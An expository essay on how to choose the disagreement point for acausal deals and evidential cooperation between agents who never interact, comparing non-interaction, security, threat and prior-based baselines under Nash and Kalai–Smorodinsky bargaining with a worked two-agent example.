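# Choosing the disagreement point for deals between agents who never interact

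## What is a disagreement point, and how can agents who never meet have one?

In bargaining theory, a disagreement point, or baseline, is the pair of payoffs that two parties receive if they make no deal. If a house sale falls through, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. The disagreement point is then what the house is worth to the seller and what the money is worth to the buyer. Economists measure each side's gain from a deal from this point, so changing it changes what counts as an even division, even if the possible deals stay the same.

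Buyers and sellers of houses can see their baseline, which is what each has if there is no deal. Some philosophers and computer scientists study deals between agents who cannot meet, signal or observe each other, for instance because they live in parts of the universe too far apart for light to pass between them. Each agent must work out alone what the other would do, and act on that. If such deals are possible, deciding how the agents should divide the gains also requires a baseline. But nobody in this setting makes an offer or turns one down, so it is unclear what "no deal" would mean.

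### The bargaining problem

John Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which describes a negotiation by a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by some agreement, including an agreement to toss a coin between two other agreements. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a party's preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a gain of 3 for one party is not necessarily bigger than a gain of 2 for the other. The Pareto frontier is the edge of the feasible set, where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Sensible bargainers should end up somewhere on this frontier, but they disagree about which point to choose.

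Nash's answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

$$\max_{x}\ (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\quad\text{with } x_1\ge d_1,\ x_2\ge d_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the payoffs from the deal and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the payoffs from having none.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, applies the rule to talks between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They are negotiating the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on Union goods during its accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, which Kıbrıs values at zero for both sides. In the simplest version, a deal gives the Union $1-t$ and the candidate $t$. The product $(1-t)t$ is largest at $t=1/2$, so each side gets a half. If failure were worth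 0.2 to the Union, the product would become $(0.8-t)t$, the tariff would drop to 0.4, and the Union would get 0.6, even though every possible agreement would be worth the same as before.

Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary at first sight. Nash derived it from four conditions on a reasonable solution. It should lie on the Pareto frontier. If the two parties' positions are mirror images of each other, they should get equal payoffs. Rescaling a party's utility numbers should make no difference to what actually happens. And if the parties would choose some outcome from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options drop out. (This last condition usually goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and critics of Nash's solution tend to attack it first.)

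Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, set the zero of each utility scale so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the units so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of that outcome with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric region whose upper edge is the line $u_1+u_2=2$. In that larger region, symmetry and the Pareto condition pick out (1, 1). Cutting the region back to the original set removes only alternatives that the parties did not choose, so (1, 1) is still the solution. The disagreement point enters the proof at the first step, as the zero of both scales. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the Pareto condition with a requirement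 that both parties end up above the disagreement point gives the same solution.

Nash did not have to worry in 1950 about where the disagreement point comes from, because he confined his paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. He called the point the "anticipation of no cooperation". In his worked example, Bill and Jack barter their possessions. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Without the swap, each keeps what he had, and this fully describes the disagreement point. The point needs much more explanation when each party's independent choices can already help or hurt the other.

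### Deals without contact

Explanations of cooperation at a distance usually start with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one computer program. Each copy can either take $1 for itself or have $3 sent to the other copy, and the copies cannot communicate. They get $3 each if both send and $1 each if both take. Whatever the other copy does, a copy gets $1 more by taking. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, therefore recommends taking, and the copies end up with $1 each. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what an agent should expect given that it performs them. Because the copies run the same code on the same problem, one copy's sending is very strong evidence that the other sends too. A copy should therefore expect about $3 if it sends and about $1 if it takes, so evidential decision theory recommends sending. Douglas Hofstadter called this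 kind of reasoning superrationality.

Not everyone accepts the evidential answer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer for a prisoner's dilemma between two very similar agents. Language models told how similar the other player is have given both answers. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80% similarity defected in one transcript because defection was dominant, and cooperated in another because the expected payoff was higher (1.6 against 1.4). The problem of choosing a baseline arises only for those who accept the evidential answer or something like it.

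Acausal trade extends the idea to agents who need not be copies or even similar. The LessWrong reference article *Acausal trade* describes agents who each predict what the other wants and act to provide it, leaving both better off, though they cannot communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. They gain because their values and circumstances differ. For example, an agent that mostly needs time may have plenty of space but little time, so it can do little for itself but a lot for an agent that mostly needs space. The other agent may be in the opposite position. Neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer, so each must rely on predicting the other. If an agent intends to accept help without giving any, a good predictor will foresee this and not help it.

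How completely the agents are separated matters. A similarly titled post, *Acausal Trade*, contrasts a copy in the next room with a copy in the next universe. Copies in adjoining rooms will interact after they have decided, but copies in separate universes never will.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the version of the idea that might apply to people. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combines superrationality with the suggestion from physics that the universe, or a multiverse, is very large. A world that large probably contains other civilisations whose members reason much as humans do but care about different things. If humans take these distant agents' values into account, that is evidence that the agents do the same for human values. Everyone may gain, because pursuing a single goal in one place tends to have diminishing returns,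 and pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals everywhere can serve each goal better.

The most detailed formal model is in Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Treutlein reserves "acausal trade" for deals that agents reach by simulating one another, which is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He treats ECL as the special case where agents rely on the similarity of their decision-making instead of simulation. He sees no principled line between the two, and it is hard to see where one would fall when choosing a baseline. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) raises the more basic doubt that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a human who compromises learns rather little about what agents with other values will do, and there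 may be little gain to divide.

### Why treat it as bargaining when nobody bargains?

Exact copies have one obvious way to cooperate, but agents with different values and resources face a frontier of possible compromises. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, one agent holds 10 units of a resource and the other holds 5. The richer agent's utility equals the total number of units the two spend on its aims. The poorer agent's utility has diminishing returns, and it gains $\sqrt{2y}$ when either agent spends $y$ units on its aims. If each spends everything on itself, they get 10 and about 3.16. With that outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution has each agent spend about 1.85 units on the poorer agent's aims and the rest on the richer agent's. Their utilities rise to roughly 11.3 and 3.85. Many other splits would also leave both better off, and knowing that similar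 agents decide similarly isn't enough to choose among them.

It also matters that the agents single out the same one. Treutlein proves that they can reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities (kinks in the frontier allow a little slack). The reason is the one economists give for ordinary trade. Suppose the two agents' aims are A and B, and that getting one more unit of A means giving up 2 units of B in the first universe and 4 in the second. If the agent in the second universe gives up 1 unit of A for 4 of B, and the agent in the first gives up 3 units of B for 1.5 of A, the total across both universes rises by half a unit of A and one unit of B. Agents who use different weights miss gains of this kind.

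This need to select a compromise is Treutlein's main reason for modelling ECL as a bargaining problem. He adds that a bargaining solution with simple, plausible axioms could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose independently because it stands out. If humans look for a natural rule and find the Nash solution, perhaps similar agents elsewhere do too. Treutlein acknowledges that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility, not the result of an equilibrium analysis. ECL also resembles acausal trade. An agent deciding whether to cooperate has to work out what the other would do if it did, which means modelling an agent that is trying to answer the same question about it. A commitment by either agent can change what the other infers, so the process is already much like a negotiation, even though each agent reasons alone.

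Requiring consistent beliefs is not enough to select a compromise. The natural candidate for such a requirement is the dependency equilibrium, a concept that Treutlein takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. Treutlein shows that every outcome that is better than independent action for some agents and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. These outcomes can include both stingy and generous compromises, so choosing between them still requires a bargaining rule and the baseline that the rule takes as its input.

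### A no-deal outcome that nobody observes

Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs every party's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point alone by saying no. In the accession talks, a delegation would do this by walking out. The status-quo tariff is public, so both delegations know roughly what would follow. If the talks succeed, that outcome never occurs, so a hypothetical baseline is not unique to agents in separate universes. Those agents differ from the delegations because they have no act of refusal with known consequences.

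In ECL, an agent acts on a belief about how its action correlates with the actions of others. No one makes a proposal, and there are no talks to break down. Treutlein concedes that it is therefore unclear what the non-compromise outcome should be. He considers the question of what agents would do without ECL important whether or not one uses a bargaining model.

One way to define a disagreement point is to specify the agents' actions first and then work out the payoffs. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by Diffractor, describes a set-up in which each player names a fallback strategy in case they cannot agree, and the two fallbacks, played against each other, define the disagreement point. Similarly, an agent's default action is what it does, or would do, if there is no deal. Agents who never meet cannot tell each other their fallbacks, so each has to work out both default actions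 by itself. "If there is no deal" can also mean several things, from one agent opting out to neither ever having thought of dealing.

The agents will also never find out whether they got the disagreement point right. Neither performs its default action if the deal holds, and each sees only its own side of the outcome if the deal fails. Human negotiators who misjudge each other's alternatives usually get some correction, such as a rejected offer, but these agents get none. Two agents could agree on everything else, including the use of the Nash solution, and still aim at different points on the frontier because they started from different disagreement points. By the argument about common weights, that will usually waste some of the gains, though Treutlein leaves open how much.

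### Two jobs for one number

So far the baseline has served two purposes. Agents use it to decide whether to join, since nobody has reason to join a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. It is also the point from which the bargaining rule measures gains when setting the split.

Treutlein rejects a rival method of compromise, suggested by Oesterheld, because it can leave an agent with no reason to participate. The method rescales everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, then maximises their sum, without using a disagreement point. Treutlein constructs a two-player game where both players get 0 if each follows its own interest, and where the method selects an outcome worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other. The total is higher, but the player at −1 would do better to stay out. If it can foresee this, it will not take part, and the other player will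 not get its 3 either.

Economists who study ordinary bargaining have found that the two jobs can call for different numbers. Imagine two people dividing 10 units. While they haggle both get nothing, and one of them has an offer worth 4 from somebody else. A common method puts that outside offer into the Nash formula as a disagreement payoff, and gets a split of 7 to 3. But if the two would otherwise settle on 5 each, the person with the outside offer has no reason to take it, and a warning that they might is not believable. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, analysed bargaining as a sequence of moves and predicted that outside options make no difference to the deal unless a bargainer would really go elsewhere. In their laboratory test this prediction performed well against the conventional one. On their view an offer of 4 leaves the split at 5 to 5, while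 an offer of 6 moves it to 6 to 4, just enough to keep the person at the table. (The conventional method would give 8 to 2.)

In symbols, one can keep the two jobs apart by writing

$$\max_{x}\ (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\quad\text{with } x_1\ge r_1,\ x_2\ge r_2$$

where $r$ is the least that each party will accept and $d$ is the point from which the rule measures gains. For people at a table there is a fact that helps to settle $d$, namely what they live on while the talks drag on. Agents in separate universes have no talks, so nothing drags on and that fact has no counterpart. They can still give $r$ and $d$ different values, but they will have to find their reasons for choosing $d$ somewhere else.

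### Ana and Ben

A small example makes it possible to compare the candidates with numbers. It is an invention for that purpose and has no source in the literature. Ana and Ben live in disconnected universes, and each cares about what happens in both. Their utilities are additively separable, which means that each person's total is a sum of independent contributions, one from each agent's action. In Treutlein's notation,

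$$u_i(a)=\sum_j u_{i,j}(a_j)$$

where $u_{i,j}(a_j)$ is what agent $j$'s action contributes to agent $i$. What Ben's action is worth to Ana thus does not depend on what Ana does. For agents who cannot touch each other's surroundings this is a natural assumption, though it leaves out some real value systems. Someone who cares about the average happiness of everyone in existence does not fit, nor does someone for whom the tenth cathedral matters less if nine already stand in another universe.

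| Action | Contribution to Ana | Contribution to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does her own work | 0 | 0 |
| Ana helps Ben | −1 | +3 |
| Ana harms Ben | −1 | −10 |
| Ben does his own work | 0 | 0 |
| Ben helps Ana | +3 | −1 |

Each agent's payoff is the sum of both agents' contributions to it. If both do their own work, the payoffs (Ana's first) are (0, 0), and if both help, they are (2, 2). If Ana harms Ben while he does his own work, they are (−1, −10). An agent can also mix actions, either by choosing at random or by splitting their effort. If Ana spends half her effort on helping and half on her own work, she contributes (−0.5, +1.5), whatever Ben does.

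The harmful action is what makes the example awkward. It costs Ana as much as helping does and brings her nothing directly, so she would never choose it for its own sake. Ben has nothing like it. Nash's simplifying assumption of 1950 fails here, because Ana can take 10 units from Ben without his consent, and a theory of the baseline has to say whether that ability should count for anything in a deal under which she never uses it. Four candidates appear in what follows, and they do not all give Ana and Ben the same split:

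- The non-interaction baseline is the pair of payoffs when each agent pursues its own aims as if no deal were possible.
- The security baseline is the pair of payoffs that the agents can each guarantee themselves, whatever the other does.
- The threat baseline is the pair of payoffs when each agent picks its default action to improve its share of the deal.
- The prior-based baseline is the pair of expected no-deal payoffs under a probability distribution over how the parties might behave.

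## How much does the baseline change who gets what?

The effect is easiest to see when the parties can pass payoffs to each other at a fixed rate, as two people can with money. Economists call this transferable utility. If there are $S$ units in all, party 2 gets whatever party 1 does not, and the Nash solution maximises $(x_1-d_1)(S-x_1-d_2)$. The two factors always add up to the same number, so their product is largest when they are equal. That gives

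$$x_1=\frac{S+d_1-d_2}{2}$$

Each party gets its disagreement payoff, and they split the rest evenly. With 10 units to divide and nothing for either party without a deal, each gets 5. If party 1 has a fallback worth 2, its share rises to 6. Its share also rises to 6 if it instead finds a way to leave party 2 at −2 without a deal. A party gains half a unit whether it raises its own disagreement payoff by one unit or lowers the other party's by one. By this formula, someone bargaining with a neighbour can gain as much from learning to burn down the neighbour's barn as from learning a second trade, at least if burning the barn doesn't lower their own payoff.

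In larger groups, a party gains less from lowering a single rival's disagreement payoff. In a group of $n$, each party gets its own disagreement payoff plus $1/n$ of what remains after everyone's disagreement payoffs are subtracted from the total. Vohra and Ray (2025) discuss a more general form of this rule in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*. Among ten parties, a party gains 0.9 by raising its own disagreement payoff by one unit, and 0.1 by lowering one rival's by the same amount. An action that lowered all nine rivals' disagreement payoffs by one unit each would gain it 0.9.

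Most utilities are not transferable, and then the shape of the frontier affects the size of the effect but not its direction. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) held the feasible set fixed, raised one party's disagreement payoff, and found that the best-known bargaining solutions all raise that party's payoff. Bossert lists the Nash solution among those Thomson covered. Thomson also tested a stronger requirement, that only this party should gain, and the solutions generally fail it. With two parties on the frontier, one side's gain must be the other's loss, but when there are three or more, another party can also gain.

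### Ana and Ben under three baselines

For Ana and Ben, helping fully lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3, so they get (2, 2) if both help fully. If Ana cuts back her help while Ben still helps fully, the payoffs move in a straight line from (2, 2) towards (3, −1). If Ben cuts back instead, they move in a straight line towards (−1, 3). These two lines form the frontier, with a corner at (2, 2). No point on the frontier involves Ana harming Ben, because any outcome in which she harms him is worse for both than some other outcome.

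Let $h$ be the share of her effort that Ana spends on helping, while Ben helps fully. The payoffs are $(3-h,\ 3h-1)$, and the Nash solution maximises

$$(3-h-d_A)(3h-1-d_B)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are Ana's and Ben's disagreement payoffs. Three of the candidate baselines assign them fixed numbers. (The fourth, an average over a prior, depends on the prior.)

The non-interaction baseline is (0, 0), since without a deal both would do their own work. The product is then $(3-h)(3h-1)$, which peaks at 4 when Ana helps fully and each gets 2.

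Under the threat baseline, Ana's default action is to harm Ben, because she would lose little by it compared with how much the threat raises her share of the deal. Ben has no threat to make, so he does his own work, and the baseline is (−1, −10). The product becomes $(4-h)(3h+9)$. It equals 36 whether Ana helps fully or not at all, and it peaks at 36.75 when she helps with half her effort, which gives Ana 2.5 and Ben 0.5.

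The security baseline is (0, −10). Ana can guarantee herself 0 by doing her own work, but Ben can guarantee himself only −10 because he can't stop Ana from harming him. The product of their gains is then $(3-h)(3h+9)$, which falls from 27 if Ana gives no help to 24 if she helps fully, so she gives none and they get (3, −1).

Ben helps fully under all three baselines, while Ana helps fully, by half, or not at all, depending on the baseline. The last outcome is strange for a theory of mutual benefit, because Ben works for Ana, gets nothing back, and ends up at −1, when he would have had 0 if the idea of a deal had never come up. The Nash solution still keeps its guarantee that nobody ends up below the baseline, since Ben's −1 is 9 units above his baseline of −10, while Ana gains only 3.

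It may also seem odd that the security baseline treats Ben worse than the threat baseline, when his disagreement payoff is −10 in both. The difference is the 1 unit that harming him would cost Ana. The threat baseline charges her for it. The security baseline works out each person's guarantee separately, so it combines Ben's payoff if Ana harms him with Ana's payoff if she doesn't. The share formula shows what that one unit is worth. On this part of the frontier, 1 unit for Ana trades against 3 for Ben, and allowing for that exchange rate turns the formula into

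$$x_A=\frac{8+3d_A-d_B}{6}$$

which holds as long as the answer lies between 2 and 3. One unit of $d_A$ is worth half a unit to Ana, and she loses exactly that in moving from the security baseline to the threat baseline.

From a disagreement point of (0, 0), the formula would give Ana 1.33, which is off this part of the frontier, so the solution stays at the corner. If Ana's disagreement payoff is 0, Ben's can fall from 0 to −4 before he loses anything. Below that, he loses half a unit for each further unit it falls. Ana's large capacity for harm therefore changes the split a great deal, though a modest one would not have changed it at all. On a smoothly curved frontier, every change in their relative positions shifts the split a little.

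### Would another rule help?

Some of this sensitivity comes from the Nash product. The best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, starts from the most each party could hope for, which Kıbrıs defines as the party's highest payoff in any deal that leaves the others no worse off than the baseline. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their hoped-for gain over the baseline, and makes that fraction as large as possible. From the threat baseline of (−1, −10), Ana and Ben could each hope for a payoff of 3, a gain of 4 for her and 13 for him. The largest fraction they can both get is 84%, which gives them payoffs of about (2.36, 0.92).

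| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Threat | (−1, −10) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.36, 0.92) |
| Security | (0, −10) | (3, −1) | (2.49, 0.52) |

Under both solutions, a terrible disagreement payoff makes whatever Ben gets count as a large gain. Ben does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it also takes into account the gain he could have hoped for, which the terrible payoff enlarges too. Even so, the baseline matters more than the rule in this example. Changing the baseline changes what Ben gets by as much as 3 units under the Nash solution, while changing the rule changes it by about 1.5 at most.

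Treutlein nevertheless prefers the Nash solution for cooperation across universes, partly because many distant agents may share the same values. If three agents divide one unit of utility and two of them want the same thing, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pair's shared goal half of the unit, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds. He also thinks the Nash solution is the more likely Schelling point, since it is simpler and has far more theory behind it.

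### What if they start from different baselines?

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the Nash solution but can't communicate to agree on a baseline. Ben helps fully whichever of the three baselines he picks, so only Ana's choice affects the payoffs. If Ben measures from (0, 0), he expects to get 2, but he gets 0.5 if Ana measures from the threat baseline and −1 if she measures from the security baseline.

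These mismatches change who gets what, but they don't waste anything, because all three outcomes lie on the frontier. That depends on the straight lines in the example. Mismatches can cause waste if helping gets harder the more one does. Suppose help at level $s$ gives the other person $2s$ and lowers the helper's own payoff by $s^2$. If both measure from (0, 0), each helps at level 1 and ends up with a payoff of 1.

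Now suppose that each overestimates their own power. Ana thinks that without a deal she would have 0 and Ben −10.5, and Ben thinks the reverse. With her baseline, the Nash solution has Ana helping at level 1/2 and Ben at level 2, so she expects a payoff of 3.75. Ben makes the same calculation with the names swapped. So both help at level 1/2, and each gets 0.75, a quarter less than they could have had. They do even worse if each thinks the other has the stronger position, because both then help at level 2, spending 4 units to receive 4, and gain nothing.

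When both help at the same level $s$, each gets $2s-s^2$, or $1-(1-s)^2$, so the loss is the square of the error. A 10% error in how much to help reduces the gain by 1%, and a 50% error reduces it by 25%. If real cases are at all like this one, distant agents can tolerate small differences in their baselines, but not the kind of difference there is between a baseline that includes harm and one that doesn't.

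The agents also don't need to agree about everything in the baseline. With transferable utility, only the difference $d_1-d_2$ affects the split, so two agents can disagree about how bad it would be to have no deal, provided their estimates differ by the same amount for both parties. Similarly, moving the disagreement point straight towards the Nash solution doesn't change the solution. For instance, (0.75, −4.75) lies halfway between the threat baseline and (2.5, 0.5), and it also leads to (2.5, 0.5). *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) treats this property as an axiom. Only the weighted egalitarian solutions, which keep the parties' gains in fixed proportions, satisfy it together with the paper's other conditions, one of which is that a party's payoff must strictly fall whenever anyone else's disagreement payoff rises. The Nash solution doesn't meet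 this strict condition, as the corner at (2, 2) shows. That may suit distant agents, because small errors in their estimates of the baseline won't always change the outcome.

People negotiating in person could settle such differences by declaring their positions. Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each player announces a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the set of possible deals shrinks so that nobody can get more than they asked for, and the players apply their rules again to what remains. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce the Nash solution. But the players must announce their rules to each other, and they start from the same disagreement point, so the game can't settle a difference over that point.

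Agents who reason alike can also treat their own choice of baseline as evidence about what the others choose. Oesterheld uses this to argue for weighing everyone's values impartially, since an agent that favours its own values in the compromise should expect others to favour theirs. In the smooth variant, this is a reason to help at level 1 instead of level 1/2. The argument is less useful to the original pair, because "measure from what each can guarantee" and "measure from what each would do alone" are both impartial rules. Ana does better under the first only because she happens to be the one who can do harm.

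### Subtracting a payoff, or using it as a floor

The calculations so far subtract each party's no-deal payoff from what it gets. The alternative is to use the no-deal payoffs only as a floor on what each party gets. Treating outside offers this way fit the results well in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues.

An earlier paper, *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986), explains when each treatment is right. It analyses bargainers who take turns making offers and who settle either because they dislike delay or because the talks might collapse at any moment. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points. The bargainers should subtract what they receive during the talks if the pressure comes from delay, or what they would have after the talks collapsed if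 it comes from that risk. For a worker on strike, the first amount is strike pay and the second is what the best job available elsewhere would pay.

Agents in separate universes have no talks to prolong, so a failed deal between them looks more like a collapse than a long strike. This gives some reason to subtract the payoffs that would follow a failure, but not a strong one, because the derivation depends on a sequence of offers, which these agents don't exchange.

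The agents can't avoid the problem by treating every no-deal payoff as a floor and subtracting nothing. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) compares the two formulas and explains why. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, and if nothing is subtracted, the product of payoffs depends on where that zero is set. Suppose two people divide 10 units by maximising $x_1x_2$, which gives them 5 each. If we relabel the first person's scale so that every outcome scores 4 higher, the same rule maximises $(x_1+4)x_2$, and the first person's share drops from 5 to 3 although nobody's preferences have changed. The agents therefore have to subtract some payoff to fix the zero. They can subtract the payoff from doing nothing and use the payoff from walking away as a floor if the two differ, but if they are the same, the agents have to subtract that payoff.

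Ray and Vohra are mainly concerned with groups, which can walk out of a larger deal together, and they prove a sharper result for them. They keep Nash's conditions, adapted to groups, and add one more. Suppose the parties would choose $x$ over $y$ when no group could block either. Then there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs in both options, with the groups' outside options unchanged, so that the scaled-up $x$ is still a choice. The only kind of rule that satisfies all the conditions subtracts the individual disagreement payoffs and treats what any group could get on its own purely as a constraint.

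Unlike subtraction, a floor can rule out a deal altogether. Vohra and Ray give the example of three countries that agree to control pollution. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth about 10.39 in total. A country that stays out while the other two cooperate still benefits from their cleaner air and gets about 3.50. Giving all three that much would take about 10.49, so no division satisfies them all, and they end up with a partial agreement that is worse than full cooperation.

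If Ana and Ben measure gains from (0, 0) and use the payoffs from the harmful action, (−1, −10), only as a floor, the result is (2, 2). Ana's ability to hurt Ben has no effect, because both are already far above the floor. If they measure gains from (−1, −10) instead, Ben gets 1.5 units less.

A floor can also repair the security baseline. Suppose Ana and Ben still measure gains from (0, −10), but Ben will not accept less than the 0 he would get if both did their own work. Maximizing the product of their gains without this floor would leave Ben at −1, so with the floor he gets exactly 0. Ana then spends a third of her effort on helping, and the payoffs are (8/3, 0). Ana gets a third of a unit less than she would at (3, −1), but more than the 0 she would get if Ben foresaw that outcome and stayed away. Ben still gains nothing from the deal, so he is indifferent between accepting and refusing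 it.

### Can the agents do without a baseline?

Because so much depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, a method of compromise that doesn't need one would be attractive. Oesterheld suggested maximising a sum of utilities normalised to have equal variance, which seems to avoid the need for a baseline. Treutlein cites a respectable argument for this method by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who treat utility functions as votes on what to do. They show that, under rather strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variance gives every voter the same chance of changing the decision.

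In Treutlein's counterexample, the method leaves one player at −1 so that the other can have 3. This may not seem a fair test, because the second player cannot help the first in return. No outcome gives the first player more than 0, so no trade was possible. On this view, the sum of normalised utilities fails only when the parties have nothing to offer each other.

The trouble arises even when a good trade is available, as it is for Ana and Ben. Suppose each of Ana's three actions is equally likely, and each of Ben's two. Ana's utility has a variance of about 2.5, and Ben's, which includes the possibility of losing 10, has a variance of about 31. Equalising the variances means giving a unit of Ana's utility about 3.5 times the weight of a unit of Ben's. If Ana helps, she loses 1 and Ben gains 3, so by this measure her help isn't worthwhile, but Ben's clearly is. The method therefore recommends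 (3, −1), the same outcome as the security baseline.

Removing the harmful action from Ana's list makes the two variances equal and changes the answer to (2, 2). Including an action that nobody would perform under any sensible compromise therefore lowers Ben's payoff from 2 to −1. Normalising by range, so that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart, doesn't fix this. Ben's payoffs span 14 units and Ana's span 4, which again gives her units 3.5 times the weight of his. Dropping the baseline removes one hypothetical but makes the result depend on another, the full list of things that each agent could conceivably do.

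Oesterheld saw part of this difficulty and rejected normalising by range because some agents would have no reason to accept the result. A millionaire who gave a beggar's aims equal weight would spend half a fortune on them and get very little in return. Oesterheld's own test of a neutral compromise is that everyone should expect to gain equally from it. But gains have to be measured from some baseline, so this test also requires a disagreement point. The most obvious candidate is having no compromise at all, though Oesterheld does not finally settle on it.

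A defender of normalising might say that agents should choose their policy before they know which position they occupy. An agent that might turn out to be Ana or Ben could accept a rule that is hard on Ben, if it did well enough as Ana. Treutlein answers that even such an agent has some prior beliefs about its situation, and will join only if the compromise looks better than staying out, given those beliefs.

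The simplest fix is to keep the weighted sum but exclude any outcome that leaves someone below their no-deal payoff. Kıbrıs notes this remedy for sum-maximising rules in general. For Ana and Ben, with a floor of 0, it gives (8/3, 0). The agents no longer need a point to measure gains from, but they still need to know what Ben would have had without a deal.

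## Should the baseline be what each agent would do without the other?

The non-interaction baseline measures gains relative to what would have happened if Ana and Ben had never thought of a deal and had each done their own work. Most people would probably try this baseline first, and Ana's ability to harm Ben doesn't affect it.

The idea works best when utilities are additively separable. Each agent can then find its default action by maximising $u_{i,i}(a_i)$, the utility it gets from its own action. If all agents do this, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. Many games have several Nash equilibria, so a baseline built on them would need a further rule for picking one, but a separable game has only one, apart from ties. Treutlein considers this equilibrium a plausible disagreement point for ECL.

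His reason comes from the theory of dependency equilibria. If the agents' decisions are independent, the Nash equilibrium is the only dependency equilibrium, so it describes what they would do without the evidence that makes cooperation worthwhile.

The baseline can depend heavily on how agents break ties, however. If Ana lost nothing by harming Ben, doing so would be as good for her as doing her own work, and Ben's baseline could be either 0 or −10. The theory would then need a rule for indifferent agents, for instance that they choose whatever is better for others.

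An agent can find its own default action without knowing anything about other agents, but it can't work out the disagreement point that way. In Treutlein's model of a large world there are $n$ agents, and an agent's type $t$ is its values and circumstances. If $\alpha_t$ is what agents of type $t$ do, such an agent expects a utility of

$$EU_t(\alpha)=u_{t,t}(\alpha_t)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})$$

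where $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability it assigns to any given other agent being of type $t'$. The first term is what the agent does for itself, which is negligible when $n$ is huge. Nearly all of its no-deal payoff comes from elsewhere. Some comes from distant agents who share its values and work for the same ends, and some from agents with other values, whose work may help or hinder it by accident. Humans who wanted to know their own disagreement payoff would therefore have to guess how much good or harm strangers do to human values while pursuing something else.

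Some no-deal outcomes are also so bad that they seem odd as baselines. Armstrong (2016), in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, describes two people negotiating to trade water and food, who will both die if they fail. He asks whether "both dying" can be a reasonable default when neither would ever let it happen, or whether the default should be a trade just big enough to keep them both alive. This is less of a worry for agents in separate universes, who don't usually need each other's help to survive, and anyone who has never heard of ECL is already doing what the non-interaction baseline describes.

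### Four ways to take the other agent away

"Without the other" can mean at least four things:

- The other agent does not exist.
- The other agent exists, but neither agent knows about the other.
- The agents know about each other but think that no deal is possible.
- The agents know about each other, but their decisions are uncorrelated.

In the original example, Ana and Ben get (0, 0) on all four readings. To see the first one come apart from the rest, suppose that Ben keeps a forest for reasons of his own, whatever else he does, and that Ana values its existence at 7. If Ben did not exist, Ana would have 0. If he exists and there is no deal, she has 7. Measured from (7, 0), the Nash solution has both of them help fully, and they get (9, 2). Measured from (0, 0), it maximises

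$$(6+3g)(3-g)$$

where $g$ is the share of his effort that Ben spends on helping, while Ana helps fully. The product peaks at $g=1/2$, which gives (7.5, 2.5). Ana is in effect paying Ben for a forest that he would have kept anyway.

This baseline causes a worse problem if Ana hates the forest and values it at −7. Even her best possible deal, in which Ben helps fully and she does nothing in return, leaves her at −4. If she insists on at least the 0 she would have had in a world without Ben, she must refuse every deal, although full help on both sides would make each of them 2 units better off. No deal can change whether Ben exists, so it makes little sense to measure deals against a world without him.

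Knowing about each other can change the agents' default actions, but only if their utilities aren't separable. Suppose Ana cares about the average happiness of everyone in existence. Her world contains 10 people at happiness 6, and she could add 10 more at happiness 5. If she thinks her world is the only one, she won't, because the average would fall from 6 to 5.5. But if she knows that Ben's world contains 30 people at happiness 2, she will, because the average would rise from 3 to 3.4. If Ben cares about total happiness everywhere, his disagreement payoff is 50 units higher when Ana knows about his world.

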